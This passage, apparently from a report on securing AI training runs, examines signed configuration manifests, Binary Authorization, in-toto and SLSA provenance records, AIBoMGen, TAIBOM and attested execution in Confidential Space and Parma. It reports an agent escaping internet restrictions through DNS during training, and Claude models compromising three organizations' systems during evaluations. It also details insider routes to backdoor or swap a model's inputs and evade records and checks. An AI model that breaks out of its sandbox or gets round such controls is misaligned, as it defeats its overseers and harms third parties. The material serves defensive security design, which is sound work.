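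Approvers may skim a list of several hundred settings. Most settings will match the previous run, so a tool could show approvers only the differences. Spradlin and colleagues consider easy comparison one of the technical requirements for reviewing configuration in the same way as code. The tool also has to write every value in a standard form. Otherwise `0.00002` and `2e-5` would produce different digests for the same learning rate, and researchers would soon start ignoring the alarm.

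The resolved configuration can also be incomplete. A training program normally gathers its settings in one place, and the trial start writes out only the settings gathered there. Libraries deeper in the program may read environment variables directly. On Linux, for example, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` can make a program load a chosen library before all others and use its functions in place of the usual ones, without changing the settings that the trial start writes out. The safest approach is to start the job with an empty environment and add only the variables listed in the manifest.

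That list should contain no passwords, since everyone who reviews the manifest can read it. Workload identity makes it easier to leave them out, because the job gets its credentials from the agent after the job starts.

Values from a settings server are the hardest to handle because they may change after the launch. BAB's rule covers settings that someone provides when deploying a job. For later changes, Spradlin and colleagues note that companies often need a separate system in which several people approve them. The example job avoids the problem by leaving the settings server off its list of permitted destinations, so a researcher has to copy the server's values into the settings before launch, where the digest covers them.

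Teams have good reasons to change settings during a run, such as lowering the learning rate when training becomes unstable. If each change needed new signatures, 2,048 accelerators might sit idle while the team looked for the approvers. The manifest could instead permit a range, say a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.00002, and require the job to log every change. This is reasonable for the learning rate, but even a modest range for the share of each data source could let someone change what the model learns.

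### Emergencies and daily checks

Google lets its staff bypass BAB in an emergency, when restoring a service may require unreviewed code. They must set a special flag and give a justification. BAB logs the job with a snapshot of its code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the identity. Spradlin and colleagues say bypasses should be rare, because auditors cannot pick out a malicious one among hundreds of routine ones.

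The case for a bypass is weaker in training, because a training run can wait at its last checkpoint, whereas a search engine outage affects users at once. If an accelerator-hour costs $2, a day's delay to the example job costs about $98,000. A developer that requires approval because the run could be dangerous should probably accept that cost.

A bypass also has longer-lasting consequences for a training job than for a web service. A team can replace unreviewed code in a web service the next day and restore normal operation, although it can't undo any data leak. If unreviewed code trains a model for a day, its effects remain in the weights, and the team would have to discard every checkpoint since the bypass to remove them.

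BAB has a similar delay when it checks running jobs, which it does at least once a day, mainly to find jobs that started under an outdated policy or an emergency bypass. The example job uses 49,152 accelerator-hours in a day, almost 5 percent of its compute cap. When BAB finds a violation, it notifies the service's owners so they can fix it. The owner of a training run may be the researcher who caused the violation, so the notice should go to the approvers too.

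A service that has no access to sensitive data, or has an approved exception, may have a weaker policy from the start. The policy may require only that Google can trace the code to its source, or it may turn BAB off. A laboratory that copied this rule would have to decide what counts as sensitive. A job that reads only public program code would seem harmless by Google's standard, even if it produced a dangerous model.

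### The exception for machine learning

Google Cloud writes that human review before deployment does not suit a few kinds of work, notably the iterative development of machine-learning code. Google uses other controls for such work, but the paper does not describe them. Review is probably a poor fit for machine learning because a researcher may launch dozens of short experiments a day, each with a small change, and most would take longer to review than to run.

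Taken broadly, this exception would cover most of what happens on a research cluster. But the code for a three-week run on 2,048 accelerators has usually settled by the time the run starts, and a day of review adds little to the run's length. A laboratory could require a full manifest for large runs and only traceable code for short experiments. BAB already has a policy that requires only traceable code, and Google keeps the source code of traceable programs for at least 18 months, even if nobody submits it for review.

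The laboratory would need to guard the boundary between experiments and approved runs. Experiments often need the real base model to be useful, and even small ones can do harm. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, the success of a backdoor depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so a short, unreviewed job might be enough to implant one. The laboratory could let experiments read a copy of the base model but not write to any location from which approved runs load their weights. It should also add up the computing time of experiments that continue from one another's checkpoints, because ten jobs of 100,000 accelerator-hours each would use nearly as much as the example job.

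Tightening controls on a research cluster after people depend on it can disrupt their work. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it hardened and tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI was responding to risks from the models' behaviour. Enforcing manifests might be less disruptive, but it would affect many of the same jobs.

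Lees and Chuvakin write that when Google introduced Binary Authorization, it at first recorded violations without blocking anything, and found that its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually starts blocking violations almost immediately. A laboratory could do the same for its next large run, which is in effect a new project, and only record violations in existing experiments for a while.

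### Settings outside the job

A job can match its manifest in every field and still run in an environment that the approvers did not expect. In the training run of 20 September 2026, an agent contacted an outside chatbot through DNS. OpenAI had set up the environment to provide only a stored copy of web pages. Its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, an India.com article. The assumption failed because of a gap in the DNS filtering, which could have existed even if the digests of the job's image, data and starting weights were all correct.

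On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a comparable problem with its evaluations in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. According to Anthropic, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A manifest that repeated the instructions would also have falsely stated that the models had no internet access.

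A developer can extend the manifest to cover some of these surroundings by adding digests of the firewall rules, DNS configuration and storage permissions. Spradlin and colleagues advise treating storage permissions as configuration that only the deployment process can change. The job can also test the network before it trains, by trying to reach outside servers and stopping if it succeeds. This test finds only the routes its author thought of. In OpenAI's incident, the agent's direct requests to search engines failed at first, so a test that tried only direct connections might well have reported that the network was closed.

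## AIBoMGen and the use of in-toto and SLSA records for training

A scheduler can refuse a mismatched job, but that doesn't help someone who later receives the trained model and wants to know what went into it. That person needs a provenance record, and two open projects supply the usual formats. in-toto is a general framework for recording the steps that produce a piece of software, and SLSA specifies what the record of a software build should contain. AIBoMGen, a recent prototype, uses in-toto records for model training.

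### Layouts and links

A project that uses in-toto starts with a layout, which the project's owners sign. According to in-toto's *Getting started*, the layout lists the steps of the work and the functionaries, the people or programs authorized to perform each step. When a functionary performs a step, in-toto's software records the command and the files in a link file, which the functionary signs. The link file gives a digest for each of the step's materials (the files that go in) and products (the files that come out).

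At the end, in-toto's verification program compares the links with the layout. It checks that the owners signed the layout, that the layout has not expired, that authorized functionaries performed and signed every step with the expected commands, and that the materials and products follow the layout's rules. A rule can require one step's input to match an earlier step's output. The *Layout Creation Example* from in-toto requires the archive under inspection to match the one from the packaging step, so verification fails if someone swaps the archive in between.

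The layout corresponds to the approvers' manifest. The owners sign it before the work begins, it has an expiry date, and in-toto recommends that several owners sign it to limit the damage from a stolen key. But a layout usually covers many releases of the same software, so it fixes the steps and the signers and leaves the exact contents open. Approvers who want to fix the contents as well can make their approval the first step. A layout for the example job might then look like this:

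| Step | Who signs the link | Materials | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | the approvers | none | image `7c1e…a940`, data list `19d8…c6b7`, checkpoint `b52a…0e3d` |
| Train | the training platform | must match the products of "Approve" | final checkpoint |
| Evaluate | the evaluation team | must match the product of "Train" | test results |

If the platform's link lists a starting checkpoint with any digest other than `b52a…0e3d`, verification fails.

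in-toto doesn't tie a link to a particular supply chain, because the same step may belong to several. A researcher could therefore run the approved job twice and present only one of the two links, which would hide the other run's compute, which should count toward the cap. Including a run number and the manifest's digest in each link would help, provided someone also counts the runs.

### Statements with a subject and a predicate

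in-toto's newer format separates the artifact from the claim about it. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has four parts. The first identifies the format itself. The subject lists the artifacts by name and digest, the predicate type specifies what kind of claim follows, and the predicate contains the claim. Only the digest determines which artifact a statement applies to, so renaming a checkpoint neither breaks a statement nor transfers it to another file.

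With a bare signature on a file, the signer and the verifier have to agree beforehand what the signature means. A signed statement includes that meaning in its text, so the same key can sign a provenance record, a review or a test result. A program that uses these statements therefore has to read them. If it checked only the signature and the digest, it would accept a genuine statement that the model had failed its safety tests.

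### What SLSA adds

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) recommends in-toto statements and defines a predicate that describes how a build platform, the service that turns source code into a finished program, produced an artifact.

Three fields of the SLSA record matter most here. The external parameters are the values that a user of the platform chose, such as which code to build. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so the verifier must check them. The resolved dependencies are the files that the build fetched, with their digests. The builder identity represents the platform and all the software, hardware and people that a verifier must trust for the record to be accurate. The record can also include internal parameters, which the platform sets itself, and byproducts such as logs.

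Version 1.2 of SLSA has two separate tracks, one for builds and one for source code. Each has levels with increasingly strict requirements.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists, but anyone can easily forge it | The code is under version control |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Nobody can rewrite the history, and the system records who changed what |
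| 3 | The platform also keeps builds away from each other and from its signing key | The system continuously enforces the organization's own rules |
| 4 | Not defined | Two trusted people agree to every change |

Build level 3 would rule out some of the tampering that former colleagues allege at ByteDance. Every build has to start in a fresh environment, so an edited library can't carry over to the next build. If the platform lets people log in to a running build, the record has to list that access among the external parameters, and a verifier who expects no logins would reject the record.

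Level 3 doesn't cover a malicious insider who runs the platform. SLSA suggests questions for assessing that risk, such as roughly how many employees have privileged access and whether a second person must approve their actions. The answers may matter more than the SLSA level at a laboratory that trains models on its own cluster, because its administrators and researchers work for the same company.

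SLSA's source track can save the approvers some work. At level 4, the system that hosts the code can issue a signed summary showing that two people agreed to every change on the branch containing commit `4be1…d07c`. Their approval applies only to the final version of a change in the repository and branch where they gave it, so code copied from elsewhere needs another review. SLSA doesn't address reviewers who collude, miss a disguised flaw or approve without reading.

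### A provenance record for the example job

The shortened SLSA record below is for the example job and uses invented values. Simple names replace the web addresses that SLSA uses as identifiers.

```
{
  "subject": [{"name": "code-70b-final", "digest": "c47a…18fe"}],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "approved-training-run",
      "externalParameters": {
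        "image": "train-lm",
        "dataset": "code",
        "startingCheckpoint": "base-70b",
        "accelerators": "2048",
        "output": "/runs/example-job/"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "train-lm", "digest": "7c1e…a940"},
        {"name": "code", "digest": "19d8…c6b7"},
        {"name": "base-70b", "digest": "e81b…47d2"}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "lab-training-platform"},
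      "metadata": {"startedOn": "2027-03-01", "finishedOn": "2027-03-21"},
      "byproducts": [
        {"name": "resolved configuration", "digest": "e03b…5f12"}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Suppose the last approver signed the manifest on 24 February 2027, so that it expires on 24 March. A field-by-field comparison gives one mismatch.

| Manifest field | Approved value | Recorded value | Where the value is | Result |
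|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | `7c1e…a940` | `7c1e…a940` | resolved dependencies | match |
| Source code | `4be1…d07c` | `4be1…d07c` | separate record for the image's build | match |
| Settings | `e03b…5f12` | `e03b…5f12` | byproducts | match |
| Dataset | `19d8…c6b7` | `19d8…c6b7` | resolved dependencies | match |
| Starting checkpoint | `b52a…0e3d` | `e81b…47d2` | resolved dependencies | mismatch |
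| Permitted network destinations | three servers | none | internal parameters, if the platform includes them | unknown |
| Compute cap | 2,048 accelerators for 21 days | 2,048 accelerators for 20 days | external parameters and dates | within the cap |
| Output location | `/runs/example-job/` | `/runs/example-job/` | external parameters | match |
| Expiry | 24 March 2027 | finished on 21 March | dates | in time |

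The job started from the wrong weights, perhaps because someone had published a new version under the name `base-70b`. A verifier who followed only SLSA's main steps would still accept the record. Those steps compare the builder identity, source repository, build type and external parameters with the expected values, while checking the dependencies is optional. The external parameter here is just the name `base-70b`, which is correct. The digest that reveals the swap is among the dependencies, where SLSA recommends putting it. The resolved configuration is even less prominent because it is recorded as a byproduct, and byproducts are mainly for debugging and investigating incidents.

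A laboratory therefore needs a stricter rule than SLSA's. The verifier should compare every digest with the manifest and reject the record if it omits a dependency or lists one that the approvers didn't sign for.

SLSA also advises platforms to keep external parameters few and move settings into input files. A training platform could accept the manifest's digest as its only external parameter and read everything else from the manifest. The ordinary SLSA check would then compare that digest, which is the most important value. The platform would still have to record the digests of the files it actually loaded instead of copying them from the manifest.

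### Why training fits SLSA badly

SLSA was designed for software releases. A typical build takes minutes or hours, runs once from a clean start and produces a file that someone else may be able to rebuild exactly. SLSA's verification guidance assumes an adversary who can start builds and publish the results but can't write to the source repository or compromise any trusted system. On a training cluster, however, a researcher may be able to write to the shared storage that the job reads.

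The format has one start time and one finish time, but the example job would start about 24 times. The platform could treat each launch as a separate build and list the checkpoint it resumes from as a dependency. This would give a chain of records like the signed checkpoint records described earlier. The chain suits build level 3 better than a single record for the whole run, because one build may then affect the next only through an input listed in the record. It also produces evidence during the run.

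Undeclared dependencies are a bigger problem, because a job could meet SLSA level 3 and still load a library that its record omits. Level 3 requires the record to include all external parameters, but only a best effort at listing the files that a build fetches. SLSA's first draft had a fourth level that required fixed dependencies, no undeclared ones and a complete list in the record, but these requirements are now only ideas for a future version.

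For a trained model, the training run is the build, and under SLSA a library that the build loads is a build dependency. If the run loads a copy of PyTorch from `/shared/lib/`, that copy therefore belongs in the model's record, even though it played no part in building the training program's image. Engineers may omit it because they think of the training program as finished software and record only how they built its image. SLSA's model does exclude libraries that a finished program loads when a customer runs it, but that exclusion doesn't cover libraries loaded during training.

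A developer can find such files by monitoring the job. Witness, a tool from the in-toto project, records the processes a build starts, the files it opens and their SHA-256 digests, and its network connections. Yadav and Vishwakarma present it in *in-toto Attestations for What Really Happens in Your Build Pipeline, with Witness* as a way to record what a build did rather than what its dependency list declares. In their example, the record shows the installer pip contacting PyPI and opening a file from the package urllib3. On a training job, the same method should reveal a stray PyTorch library or an evaluation script on shared storage. But Witness, like SPIRE's agent, relies on the machine's operating system, so an administrator could probably hide a file from it.

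To check a platform's honesty, SLSA allows two or more independent platforms to repeat a build and confirm that the outputs are identical bit for bit. This check is impractical for large training runs, which seldom produce exactly the same weights twice because accelerators may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Repeating the example job even once would also cost about $2 million at $2 per accelerator-hour.

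SLSA also lets a build report the digest of its own output. According to its specification, this is harmless because a build can always copy an existing file and truthfully claim to have produced it. A build from malicious code could report a legitimate program's digest, but the verifier would reject the record because of its source. For training, the danger is that a job with entirely approved inputs could report the digest of a checkpoint trained elsewhere, if an intruder altered the program while it ran. The platform should at least compute the digest itself from the file in the job's output folder, although an intruder inside the job could still put that checkpoint there.

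### How AIBoMGen documents a training job

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that writes a signed list of a model's ingredients, known as an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), as part of training the model. The team, from Ghent University and the research centre imec, wanted to replace documentation that developers write themselves, such as the model cards on Hugging Face, because it may be incomplete or false. The platform is supposed to act as a neutral observer, so that the record doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. The team suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

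An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and training parameters through an interface that accepts nothing else. A scheduler passes the job to a worker, which downloads the files and trains the model inside a container. The worker records the settings, container image and computing resource usage. After training, it computes SHA-256 digests of all the files, including the inputs, trained model, measurements and logs, and signs an in-toto link containing the digests. Then it writes and signs the AIBOM in CycloneDX, a standard format for lists of software components, and uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

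Anyone with the platform's public key can check the result. One service verifies the AIBOM along with its link, and another verifies a link alone. A third compares a single file with the digest in the link, and a fourth downloads every file listed in the link and compares each with its digest.

Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the platform on one machine with an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. A job with 100 epochs, or passes through the dataset, took 231 seconds to train and 0.38 seconds to document. A job with five epochs took 13 seconds to train and 0.39 seconds to document. Documentation therefore added 3 percent to the training time of the shortest job and less than 0.2 percent to that of the longest.

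These figures are weak evidence about the overhead for a large model. More epochs lengthen the training but leave the files the same size, so the time for computing digests should stay constant. In a large run, most of the overhead comes from the files. The earlier calculations showed that computing their digests is practical if many machines share the work, but the Ghent experiment doesn't test this.

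The platform's guarantees depend on restricting engineers to preset workflows, which use the TensorFlow library for classification and regression on images and tables. Engineers can't run their own code, because it could falsify the record or change the files. The example job couldn't run on AIBoMGen because it uses its own training program, built on PyTorch.

The team acknowledges this trade-off and hopes that trusted execution environments will eventually allow more freedom. A laboratory could also regain some freedom by having its approvers review an image and sign its digest, so that the platform can treat the image as one of its preset workflows. Researchers could then use any library they liked, but each new image would need a review. The platform would also have to keep its signing key outside the container, because a reviewed program may still have flaws that let someone take it over.

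Several gaps remain even within the restrictions. One key signs the records for every job, so anyone who stole it could document a model that the platform had never trained. The record doesn't include a digest of the worker's own code, so someone could alter the worker to train on extra data and leave that data out of the record, and the signature would still be valid. Vandendriessche and colleagues propose adding digests of the worker's code in future, but an altered worker could record the old digest, so a separate component would have to compute them. The platform checks that a dataset has a valid structure but not that its contents are benign, so a well-formed poisoned dataset would get an accurate AIBOM.

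### Whether a record binds a job

AIBoMGen shows that a platform can document training automatically, but not that the documentation ties a job to an approval. The paper describes no step in which anyone other than the engineer approves the inputs, and the worker computes the digests only after training ends. If approvers had signed a manifest and the engineer had uploaded a different dataset, the platform would still have trained the model and accurately recorded the unapproved dataset.

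By then the computing time has been used and the model exists. A mistake means an expensive rerun. But if the approvers had refused a dataset because it would teach a model to design weapons, a record showing that the job used it anyway would come too late to prevent the model's creation.

Computing the digests after training also leaves a gap between use and check. If a job reads its data from a shared folder, an attacker could replace a file before the job reads it and restore the original before the worker computes the digest. The record would then list the approved dataset even though the job trained on different data. In AIBoMGen, the worker uses its own downloaded copy, so the attacker would have to break into the worker's container. A platform that copied this design but left the data on shared storage would lose that protection.

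in-toto already supports a better order. Its recording tool can write a preliminary link with the materials before a step begins and add the products afterwards. A training platform could compare the preliminary link with the manifest and refuse to start if they differ. Later changes would still escape the comparison, so the training program also has to check each file as it reads it.

Developers can answer much of the objection about timing by making the record a condition for using the model. SLSA describes package registries that reject an upload unless its provenance matches the expected values. A developer's checkpoint store could likewise accept a model for evaluation, further training or deployment only if its record matches a signed manifest. An insider who diverted a training run to put a secretly loyal coding assistant into the developer's products would then gain nothing, because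 the product team could not load the resulting model.

Checking the training record is a good defence if the model has to pass through the laboratory's normal release process to do harm. It offers little protection against an insider who only wants the weights, because they can copy them from the cluster before anyone examines the record. To prevent that, the laboratory would need to stop the job before it trains or restrict who can copy its output.

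A gate at the end also puts the approvers under pressure. In the example record, one of several digests is wrong, and the team has already spent about $2 million. The new version of `base-70b` may well be harmless, and the researchers will ask the approvers to amend the manifest instead of repeating the run. SLSA advises requiring something like two-party review for changes to the expected values, but reviewers may find it hard to refuse at that stage. Checking a record for every launch and every saved checkpoint would reveal the mismatch within hours, when restarting still costs little.

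A gate cannot correct a false record, and the platform's administrators can produce one that matches any manifest if they can alter the worker or use the signing key. A check before launch has the same weakness. Using both is still worthwhile if different people run them, because no single administrator could then defeat both.

### Records that cover several stages

A gate has to check more than the last training run. SLSA's build levels apply to an artifact but not to its dependencies, so a model with an excellent record of its final fine-tuning can come from a base model with no record. The checkpoint store should require an acceptable record for each earlier stage, or an explicit decision by the approvers to accept a model from outside.

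AIBoMGen covers only the training step, and Vandendriessche and colleagues leave links between AIBOMs to future work. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds, proposes a broader set of records, with separate signed descriptions for datasets, training code, configurations, weights and the software that runs the finished model. Each description refers to the components that item was made from, so a user can trace a deployed system back to its training data. AIBoMGen relies on a single platform that watches the training, whereas TAIBOM relies on dataset providers and others to sign the separate parts. The paper compares TAIBOM with existing formats on four uses, such as tracing a software flaw to the models it affects, but doesn't measure how well the design works.

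The paper acknowledges several open problems that matter for training runs. It does not settle how much detail to record about checkpoints and settings that change during a run. It also has no procedure for withdrawing a signed description when, for example, a dataset turns out to be poisoned. Without one, a gate would keep accepting models trained on that dataset, because all their digests and signatures would still be correct.

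For datasets of many petabytes, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing digests of a sample of the data. This would catch widespread corruption but, like the spot checks discussed earlier, would probably miss an insider's change to a single file. A complete list of digests takes more computation, but the developer has to read all the data for training anyway.

Many machine-learning teams already use tools such as MLflow to keep lineage logs, which record the data each job read and wrote. These logs help teams find mistakes, but someone with access may be able to edit them. In a talk on 6 October 2026, Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, presented a way to put events from these tools into signed tokens and combine them with SLSA records and evidence about the machines. They reported using the result to control a working pipeline and decide which models could move to the next stage.

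The system also detects stages that are unverified or out of order. Order matters because a model might pass its safety tests and then be trained further. Both stages could have genuine, correctly signed records, but the test results would apply to the earlier weights. A gate can catch this by requiring the digest in the test record to match the digest of the model being deployed.

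## Google Confidential Space and data released only to a measured container

Provenance records and workload identity both rely on operating system reports, which a machine's administrators can falsify. In attested execution, the processor does the reporting instead. The owner encrypts the data and releases the key only after receiving a hardware-signed statement identifying the software on the machine.

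### How a processor reports what it loaded

A TEE can be an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. Some AMD and Intel server processors encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software can't access. The hypervisor, the host program that creates virtual machines, can still stop the machine but can't read its memory.

*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Microsoft's Azure Research, describes how AMD processors measure a virtual machine. The hypervisor copies the machine's initial software into memory page by page, and a security processor on the chip adds each page to a running digest. When loading ends, the security processor fixes the digest, which is the measurement. Software inside the machine can then request a quote, which the security processor signs with a key unique to the chip. The quote contains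 the measurement, 256 bits that the host supplied at launch and can't change later, and 512 bits that the requesting software chooses. AMD's certificates show that the chip is genuine.

The hardware measures only what the machine loads at launch, so software has to measure the rest. Each program computes the digest of the next one before starting it, and adds it to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

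new value = digest(old value, digest of the next program)

A malicious program that starts late can add more entries, but it can't restore the value that a clean start would have produced. The machine also logs the entries. Anyone with the log and a signed copy of the register's value can repeat the calculation to check whether the log is complete.

### Who checks a quote and who acts on it

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues at the internet standards body IETF, defines names for the parties in this process. The right-hand column applies these names to the example job.

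| Role | Task | Example job |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself, such as a quote | Virtual machine running the training program |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | Chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Builder of the system image; approvers, for the training image |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values and issues a result | Attestation service |
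| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | Service that holds the dataset key |
| Verifier owner and relying party owner | Write the rules that these two apply | Ideally the approvers |

The attester can collect the verifier's result and present it to the relying party like a passport, or the relying party can forward the evidence to the verifier itself. To stop an attacker from reusing an old quote, the verifier can send a random number that the new quote must contain. This shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements under it may date from a startup weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that the attester's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence.

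A valid quote proves that genuine hardware loaded software with a particular measurement, but not that the software is free of flaws or hidden functions. It also doesn't cover code or data that the software fetched afterwards, unless a measured program recorded those too.

To receive a data key safely, the software in the TEE creates a key pair and puts the public key's digest in the 512 bits it can choose. The key service encrypts the data key with that public key, so only the software holding the private key can decrypt it. Otherwise, an attacker could forward a genuine machine's quote and receive the data key instead of that machine.

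### How Confidential Space starts a container

Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes a commercial service built on these ideas. An author builds a container image, an operator runs it, and resource owners supply the data. None of them has to trust the others. The operator normally has full administrative control of the cloud project, and Google expects that a malicious operator may alter disks and intercept network connections.

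The operator starts a virtual machine from Google's hardened system image, which has remote login turned off. A program called the launcher reads its instructions from a server whose contents the operator controls. It downloads the container image named there, measures the image and its configuration, and starts that one container. The operator can name any image, but the measurements will show which one was chosen. The system doesn't read code from the disk again after measuring it, in order to close the check-to-use gap.

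Google's attestation service then verifies the quote, repeats the calculation from the log and issues a signed token. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the token includes the image digest, the full list of arguments and the environment variables passed to the container. The workload presents the token to Google's access system, which grants use of the decryption key only if the token meets the resource owner's conditions. The owner can also keep the data outside Google Cloud and have another server check the token.

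Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists the conditions that an owner can set. For the example job's image, they might be:

```
assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:7c1e…a940"
&& size(assertion.submods.container.cmd_override) == 0
&& size(assertion.submods.container.env_override) == 0
&& assertion.dbgstat == "disabled-since-boot"
&& "STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
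```

The first line specifies the container image, and the next two require that the operator has not replaced its command or environment variables. The last two require the system image to be a production version that Google still supports.

An owner can also set a condition on the image's location, but the location may end in a mutable tag such as `latest`. Google's sample launch command in *Deploy workloads* also uses `latest`, but this is less of a problem because the launcher measures the new image if somebody moves the tag. An owner who checks the digest will then refuse to release the key.

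### Overriding the command and the environment

Google Cloud's *Launch policies* lists labels that an image author can add to limit what the operator may change. By default, the operator can't replace the image's command and can set only the environment variables that the author has named. The labels are part of the image's configuration, so the image digest covers them, and approvers who sign the digest also sign the launch policy.

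A researcher might set `allow_cmd_override` to true to make debugging easier, which would let the operator replace the image's command. In some images, the command is the whole instruction for starting the program, so the operator could start a shell instead. In others, a separate entry fixes the program and the command supplies only its flags, so the operator could turn off the filter for malicious code. The image digest stays the same in both cases, so an owner who checks only the digest would release the key to a job that nobody approved.

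If the author lets the operator set even one environment variable, such as `LD_PRELOAD`, the operator may be able to make the program load a different library. A large run needs some values that differ between machines, such as each machine's number. The author could permit only a variable for that number and have the program reject anything except a number from 1 to 256.

Resource owners can protect themselves against a careless author by checking the token for overrides, as the conditions above do. But the documented token doesn't list extra folders that the operator mounts or additional Linux permissions, so the owner has to read the image's labels to check what they allow. If the labels allowed it, for example, the operator could mount an empty folder over the one with the filter's rules. The program could then no longer read those rules, but the image digest would stay the same.

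### GPU support in late 2026

Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* date general support for graphics processors (GPUs), which are commonly used for training, to 29 April 2026. This support covers one machine type with a single NVIDIA H100. The token's GPU entry shows whether NVIDIA's protections are on, but it attests only to the driver, the software that controls the GPU, and not to the whole device. An owner should require the value `ON`, because the developer mode supports the same workflows with the protections disabled.

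The example job is far too large for this service. Its 980-gigabyte checkpoint is more than twelve times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100, and the run needs a different design because 2,048 accelerators must work together. A laboratory could still use Confidential Space for smaller steps, such as converting the approved documents into shards or fine-tuning a small model. Google offers the service's GPU machines only as spare capacity or through a flexible start, so even a small job may have to wait for a machine or restart.

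### A measured list of permitted actions

Confidential Space runs one container per machine, but many cloud services let the host start several containers in a virtual machine and replace them later. A program inside the machine, the guest agent, carries out the host's requests. The quote covers the guest agent and the operating system, but not the containers the host requests later. A malicious host could start the expected containers, wait until they have the data key, and then start another one that steals the data. A new quote at that point doesn't help, because the key is already on the machine.

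Johnson and colleagues solve this with an execution policy, a file that lists everything the guest agent may do. The host must put the policy's digest into the 256-bit field of the quote before the machine starts. The guest agent computes the digest of the policy it receives and compares it with that field. If the host supplied a different policy with a matching digest, the quote would not contain the digest the key service requires, and the service would refuse to release the key.

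The guest agent checks the policy before each action. When the host attaches a disk with one layer of a container image, the disk's Merkle root must be on the policy's list. Linux then verifies each block as a program reads it, so an administrator can't alter the unpacked files, which they could do on an ordinary machine. The policy also fixes the order of the layers, because a file in an upper layer hides one of the same name below it. To start a container, the host must use a command, environment variables, working folder and mounts that the policy permits. Separate rules cover starting further processes in a running container, reading its logs and dumping the state of its programs.

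The security argument works by induction. The machine starts in a measured state, and the host can change that state only through actions that the measured policy allows. If no allowed action breaks the protection, no sequence of them can. The argument therefore depends on what the policy allows. If it allows a shell, the quote shows only that the shell was permitted.

Johnson and colleagues considered an alternative in which the customer, instead of the cloud company, controls the containers from inside the TEE. This removes the company from the trusted base but adds the customer, because the customer could then start anything. In a laboratory, the researcher would be in the customer's position, so a policy that nobody can change after launch suits the approvers better.

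The TEE reduced performance by an average of 13 percent on a standard set of processor tests, and enforcing the policy reduced it by less than 1 percent more. Microsoft uses the design in its Azure Container Instances service.

### The example job as an execution policy

The approvers could translate the example job's manifest into an execution policy, but several fields would still need a check somewhere else.

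| Manifest field | Rule in the execution policy | Remaining check |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Merkle roots of its layers, in order | A trusted tool derives the roots from image `7c1e…a940` |
| Source code | None | Provenance record for the image |
| Settings | Exact command and environment variables | The program stops unless its resolved configuration has the digest `e03b…5f12` |
| Dataset | `19d8…c6b7` as an argument | The program verifies each piece of data |
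| Starting checkpoint | `b52a…0e3d` as an argument | The program verifies the file before interpreting it |
| Permitted network destinations | None | Network rules inside the measured system |
| Compute cap | None | The key service counts machines and hours |
| Output location | Exact path and permitted mounts | Storage permissions |
| Expiry | None | The key service refuses requests after the date |

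The policy would allow one container and no shell, additional processes or dumps. Suppose the policy's digest is `d30f…77be`. The approvers add this value to the manifest, and the key service releases the dataset key only if the chip is genuine, the system measurement is as expected and the policy digest is `d30f…77be`. If the host tries to start the container with an additional flag, the guest agent refuses. If a researcher adds the flag to the policy, the policy's digest changes and the key service withholds the key. The policy can't contain the manifest's digest, because each digest would then depend on the other.

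The command also has to stay the same across the run's roughly 24 starts, although most resume from a later checkpoint. The program therefore has to find the right file through the signed checkpoint records. It should use `b52a…0e3d` only when the log contains no later record for the run.

If the operator controls the firewall, it can't reliably enforce the network field. Parma's list of actions has no rule for outgoing connections, and its threat model includes an attacker who controls the network. The measured system therefore has to block other destinations itself and authenticate the three permitted servers, so that nobody can impersonate them. An operator can still withhold data. Google Cloud warns that operators may change firewall rules or restrict memory to trigger poorly tested error cases. The example job's data loader should therefore stop when it can't read a file. If it skipped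 unreadable files, an operator could remove selected training data by blocking the files that contain it.

The program still needs its digest checks even when it has the key. Google Cloud warns that encrypted data "isn't necessarily trusted data", since its owner may have poisoned it. The key service can also release a second key, under the same conditions, for signing the run's checkpoint records. A record with a valid signature would then be evidence that the approved container wrote it, unless someone had extracted the key or taken over the program.

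### Who writes and changes the release policy

The rules for releasing keys need as much protection as the manifest. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify these rules or the expected measurements compromises the whole process. If the key service rejects a researcher's image, an administrator could add the image's digest to the accepted values. The quote would be genuine, and the service would be following its rules correctly when it released the key.

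A laboratory could have a group that doesn't run the cluster operate the key service, and require the approvers' signatures for every rule change. The key service could also run in a TEE, so that the approvers can verify that it enforces this requirement before they entrust it with a key. The laboratory also has to delete any plaintext copies of the data, because anyone with access to them could bypass the key service.

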